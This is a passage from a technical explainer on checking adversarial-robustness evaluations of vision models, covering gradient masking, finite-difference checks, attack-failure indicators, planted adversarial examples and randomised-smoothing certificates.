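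*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) studies object detectors and does not propose a defence. One of the detectors, EMS-YOLO, is a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in pulses of zero or one. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042 but removed only 29% of its detections, so most of the boxes it still drew were wrong. Auto-PGD with 100 steps removed 89% of the detections but left the accuracy score at 0.056, slightly higher than after PGD.

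Kang and Baek noted that a stronger attack doing less damage looks like a sign of obfuscated gradients, but they rejected that explanation for three reasons. Attacks computed on other detectors did not transfer to EMS-YOLO, more PGD steps removed more detections, and an attack on the internal state of the spiking units affected only EMS-YOLO.

The difference in accuracy scores is indeed poor evidence of masking, because the attack minimises the detector's total confidence, not the accuracy score. But the share of detections removed is closer to the attack's goal, and it fell as the budget grew, which is another of the five warning signs. Ten-step PGD removed 75.4% of detections at 2/255, 72.2% at 4/255 and only 29.0% at 8/255, so the search was clearly failing at the largest budget. The gradients do carry useful information, as Kang and Baek say, but useful gradients can still be partly masked,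 and the failed transfers may only mean that the other detectors were poor substitutes. Kang and Baek leave query-based attacks, which could help to decide the question, to future work.

### Comparing the gradient with measured slopes

An evaluator can also check the gradient directly. For a direction v of length 1 and a small step η, a correct gradient should satisfy

v · ∇ℓ(x) ≈ [ℓ(x + ηv) − ℓ(x − ηv)] / (2η)

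The right side, called a finite difference, needs only the model's loss at two nearby images. A large mismatch means the code computes the wrong gradient or the loss is very uneven at that scale.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because a correct gradient can still be useless. In the earlier one-number classifier with logit 1000x, the computed gradient at x = 0.1 is zero. With η = 0.01, the finite difference compares the losses at 0.09 and 0.11, which also round to zero, so it matches the gradient. With η = 0.1, it compares the loss at x = 0, which is 0.69, with the loss at x = 0.2, which is zero. The measured slope is then about −3.5, which disagrees with the computed gradient. Steps about the size of the budget can therefore reveal a problem that tiny steps miss, although a large step can also produce a mismatch on any curved loss surface.

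Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used this check in *DRIFT* to argue that their defence does not mask gradients. DRIFT puts one of four small filters, chosen at random on each run, in front of an existing ImageNet classifier. Training pushes the filters' gradients to point in different directions, so that an attack on one filter is less likely to work on another. Guesmi and Shafique tested ten random directions for each image. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, and the median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on η. They took these results as a sign that the gradients were informative.

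The mismatch is small compared with the gradient's full length, but not compared with the slopes that the check was meant to confirm. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the slope along it is usually much smaller than the gradient's length. If the images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, they contained 150,528 colour values, and the typical slope in a random direction was about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. In that case, the errors were at least as large as the slopes. Attack code that always returned a gradient of zero would have had a mismatch of about 0.004 and also passed the check. It would have been more informative to measure the slope along the gradient itself, or to rerun the attack with random numbers in place of the gradient, as Räber and colleagues did.

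Guesmi and Shafique also plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth, almost flat surface. But the plot extends only 0.012 in L2 distance along each of two random directions. An L-infinity attack at 4/255 can move the same image an L2 distance of about 6.1, which is about 500 times as far.

Their own further experiment gives the clearest answer. They attacked DRIFT on ViT-B/16, another transformer, with more EOT draws per gradient:

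| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

The main results use five draws, so they overstate robust accuracy by at least 19 points at 4/255. Guesmi and Shafique correctly observe that more draws bring the attack closer to the true average gradient, but accuracy was still falling at 20 draws. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, an attacker could compute the average gradient exactly by running all four filters at every step, which takes less computation than five random draws. The paper does not report that attack. Its conclusion that DRIFT does not rely on masking is therefore unsupported.

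### Indicators of a failing attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators for finding faults in the attack's record and suggests a fix for each.

| Problem | When the indicator fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradients |
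| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The best loss still improved noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Poor substitute | The image fools the model the attack used but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence |
| Bad local optimum | An attack with no limit on the change fails | Change the loss |

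The indicator for an unfinished search fires when the attack's last steps contribute more than 1% of its total improvement. For example, if an attack lowers its loss from 5.0 to 1.0 and its best loss ten steps before the end was 1.2, the last ten steps contributed 0.2 of the total 4.0, or 5%, so the indicator fires. It serves the same purpose as FOSC but uses the losses the attack reached instead of the slope where it stopped.

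Pintor and colleagues found the third problem in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, so evaluators who used that code may have discarded adversarial examples they had already found.

They tested the indicators on seven defences, with 100 images for each. At least one indicator fired for every original evaluation, but none fired for PGD on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one. After the evaluations were repaired, the defences' accuracy fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. The highest remaining accuracy, 9%, was for k-WTA, where two indicators still fired. These were correct warnings, because Tramèr and colleagues had already found a better attack.

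Pintor and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on six newer models, most of them from RobustBench. With no limit on perturbation size, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. That judgement goes further than the evidence, which shows that the attack was faulty without a limit but not how many adversarial examples it missed at 8/255. For one of the six, the model by Carmon and colleagues, accuracy had been 59.53% under the full AutoAttack and was 55% under Auto-PGD here, a difference that a sample of 100 images could produce by chance.

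Even when no indicator detects a problem, a stronger attack may still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which finds known kinds of faults but can't prove that a program has no faults.

### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks share a difficulty: when an attack finds nothing, the evaluator doesn't know whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove it by changing the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image, their procedure works as follows:

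1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Draw random images well inside the budget around the original, and one or more at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the original and the inner images one label and the edge images another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Run the original evaluation's attack on the new network. Each edge image is an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should find one.
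5. Try about as many random images as the attack used, to check that the task is not too easy.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the test images. For a defence with a detector, the evaluator runs the test twice. The first version uses edge images that the detector accepts. The second reverses the goal, so the attack must find images that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version.

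Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed. Nobody had previously broken two of those 11 defences. The original attack on the first, a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, found a planted example only 4% of the time. This result led to the discovery of a bug in the evaluation code that let parts of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the bug and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence, by Yang and colleagues, included a detector that the original attack had ignored. A new attack that accounted for the detector reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

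The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack moved each image away from the label the model predicted instead of away from the correct label. On images the model got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted task can't reveal this bug because its new last layer always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to expose a weak attack.

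Failing the test is also limited evidence that an attack is weak, since four improved attacks scored below 95% but broke the defences they targeted. The evaluator can also adjust the test's difficulty, for instance by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted image. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random guessing does much worse. A determined researcher could still choose a setting that makes the attack look stronger than it is.

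All 13 defences were much weaker than claimed, so the study measures how often the test catches faulty evaluations, but not how often a sound evaluation of a robust model would fail the test. Because the new last layer creates a different task, an attack that finds the planted image may still miss adversarial examples for the original network. The test is still more informative than the five warning signs, because the evaluator knows the right answer in advance.

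### Certificates

A certificate avoids the question of attack strength by proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed for large networks in 2019, does this with a vote. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on each, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half under noise of standard deviation σ, no change with an L2 length below

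R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The proof treats the network as a black box and uses no gradients, so masking can't inflate the result.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a large enough R. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, with a small chance of error because p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. The bound applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may be easy to fool.

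The guarantee needs a lot of computation. Suppose all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 1.91. A larger σ increases the possible radius, but the added noise also hides detail that the network needs to recognise the image.

Guesmi and Shafique list certified accuracies for a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet of 56% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 45% at 1.0 and 20% at 3.0. An L2 radius of 1.0 covers all L-infinity changes of up to about 0.0026 per colour value, which is less than one brightness level, while tests on ImageNet commonly allow changes of four levels. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified methods had not yet matched the robustness of adversarial training. Part of that gap may arise because certified accuracy is a lower bound on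 robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Guesmi and Shafique make such a comparison between DRIFT's 55.34% accuracy under attack at a radius of 1.0 and the smoothed model's certified 45%. They warn that the two figures are not equivalent but still report that DRIFT exceeds the smoothed model. A better attack could push DRIFT below 45%, and the smoothed model's real robust accuracy could be above 55%. Attacking the smoothed model as well would narrow the range of possible values for its robust accuracy. If an attack left it with 60% accuracy, its robust accuracy on the images tested would be between 45% and 60%, even if the attack's gradients were poor.
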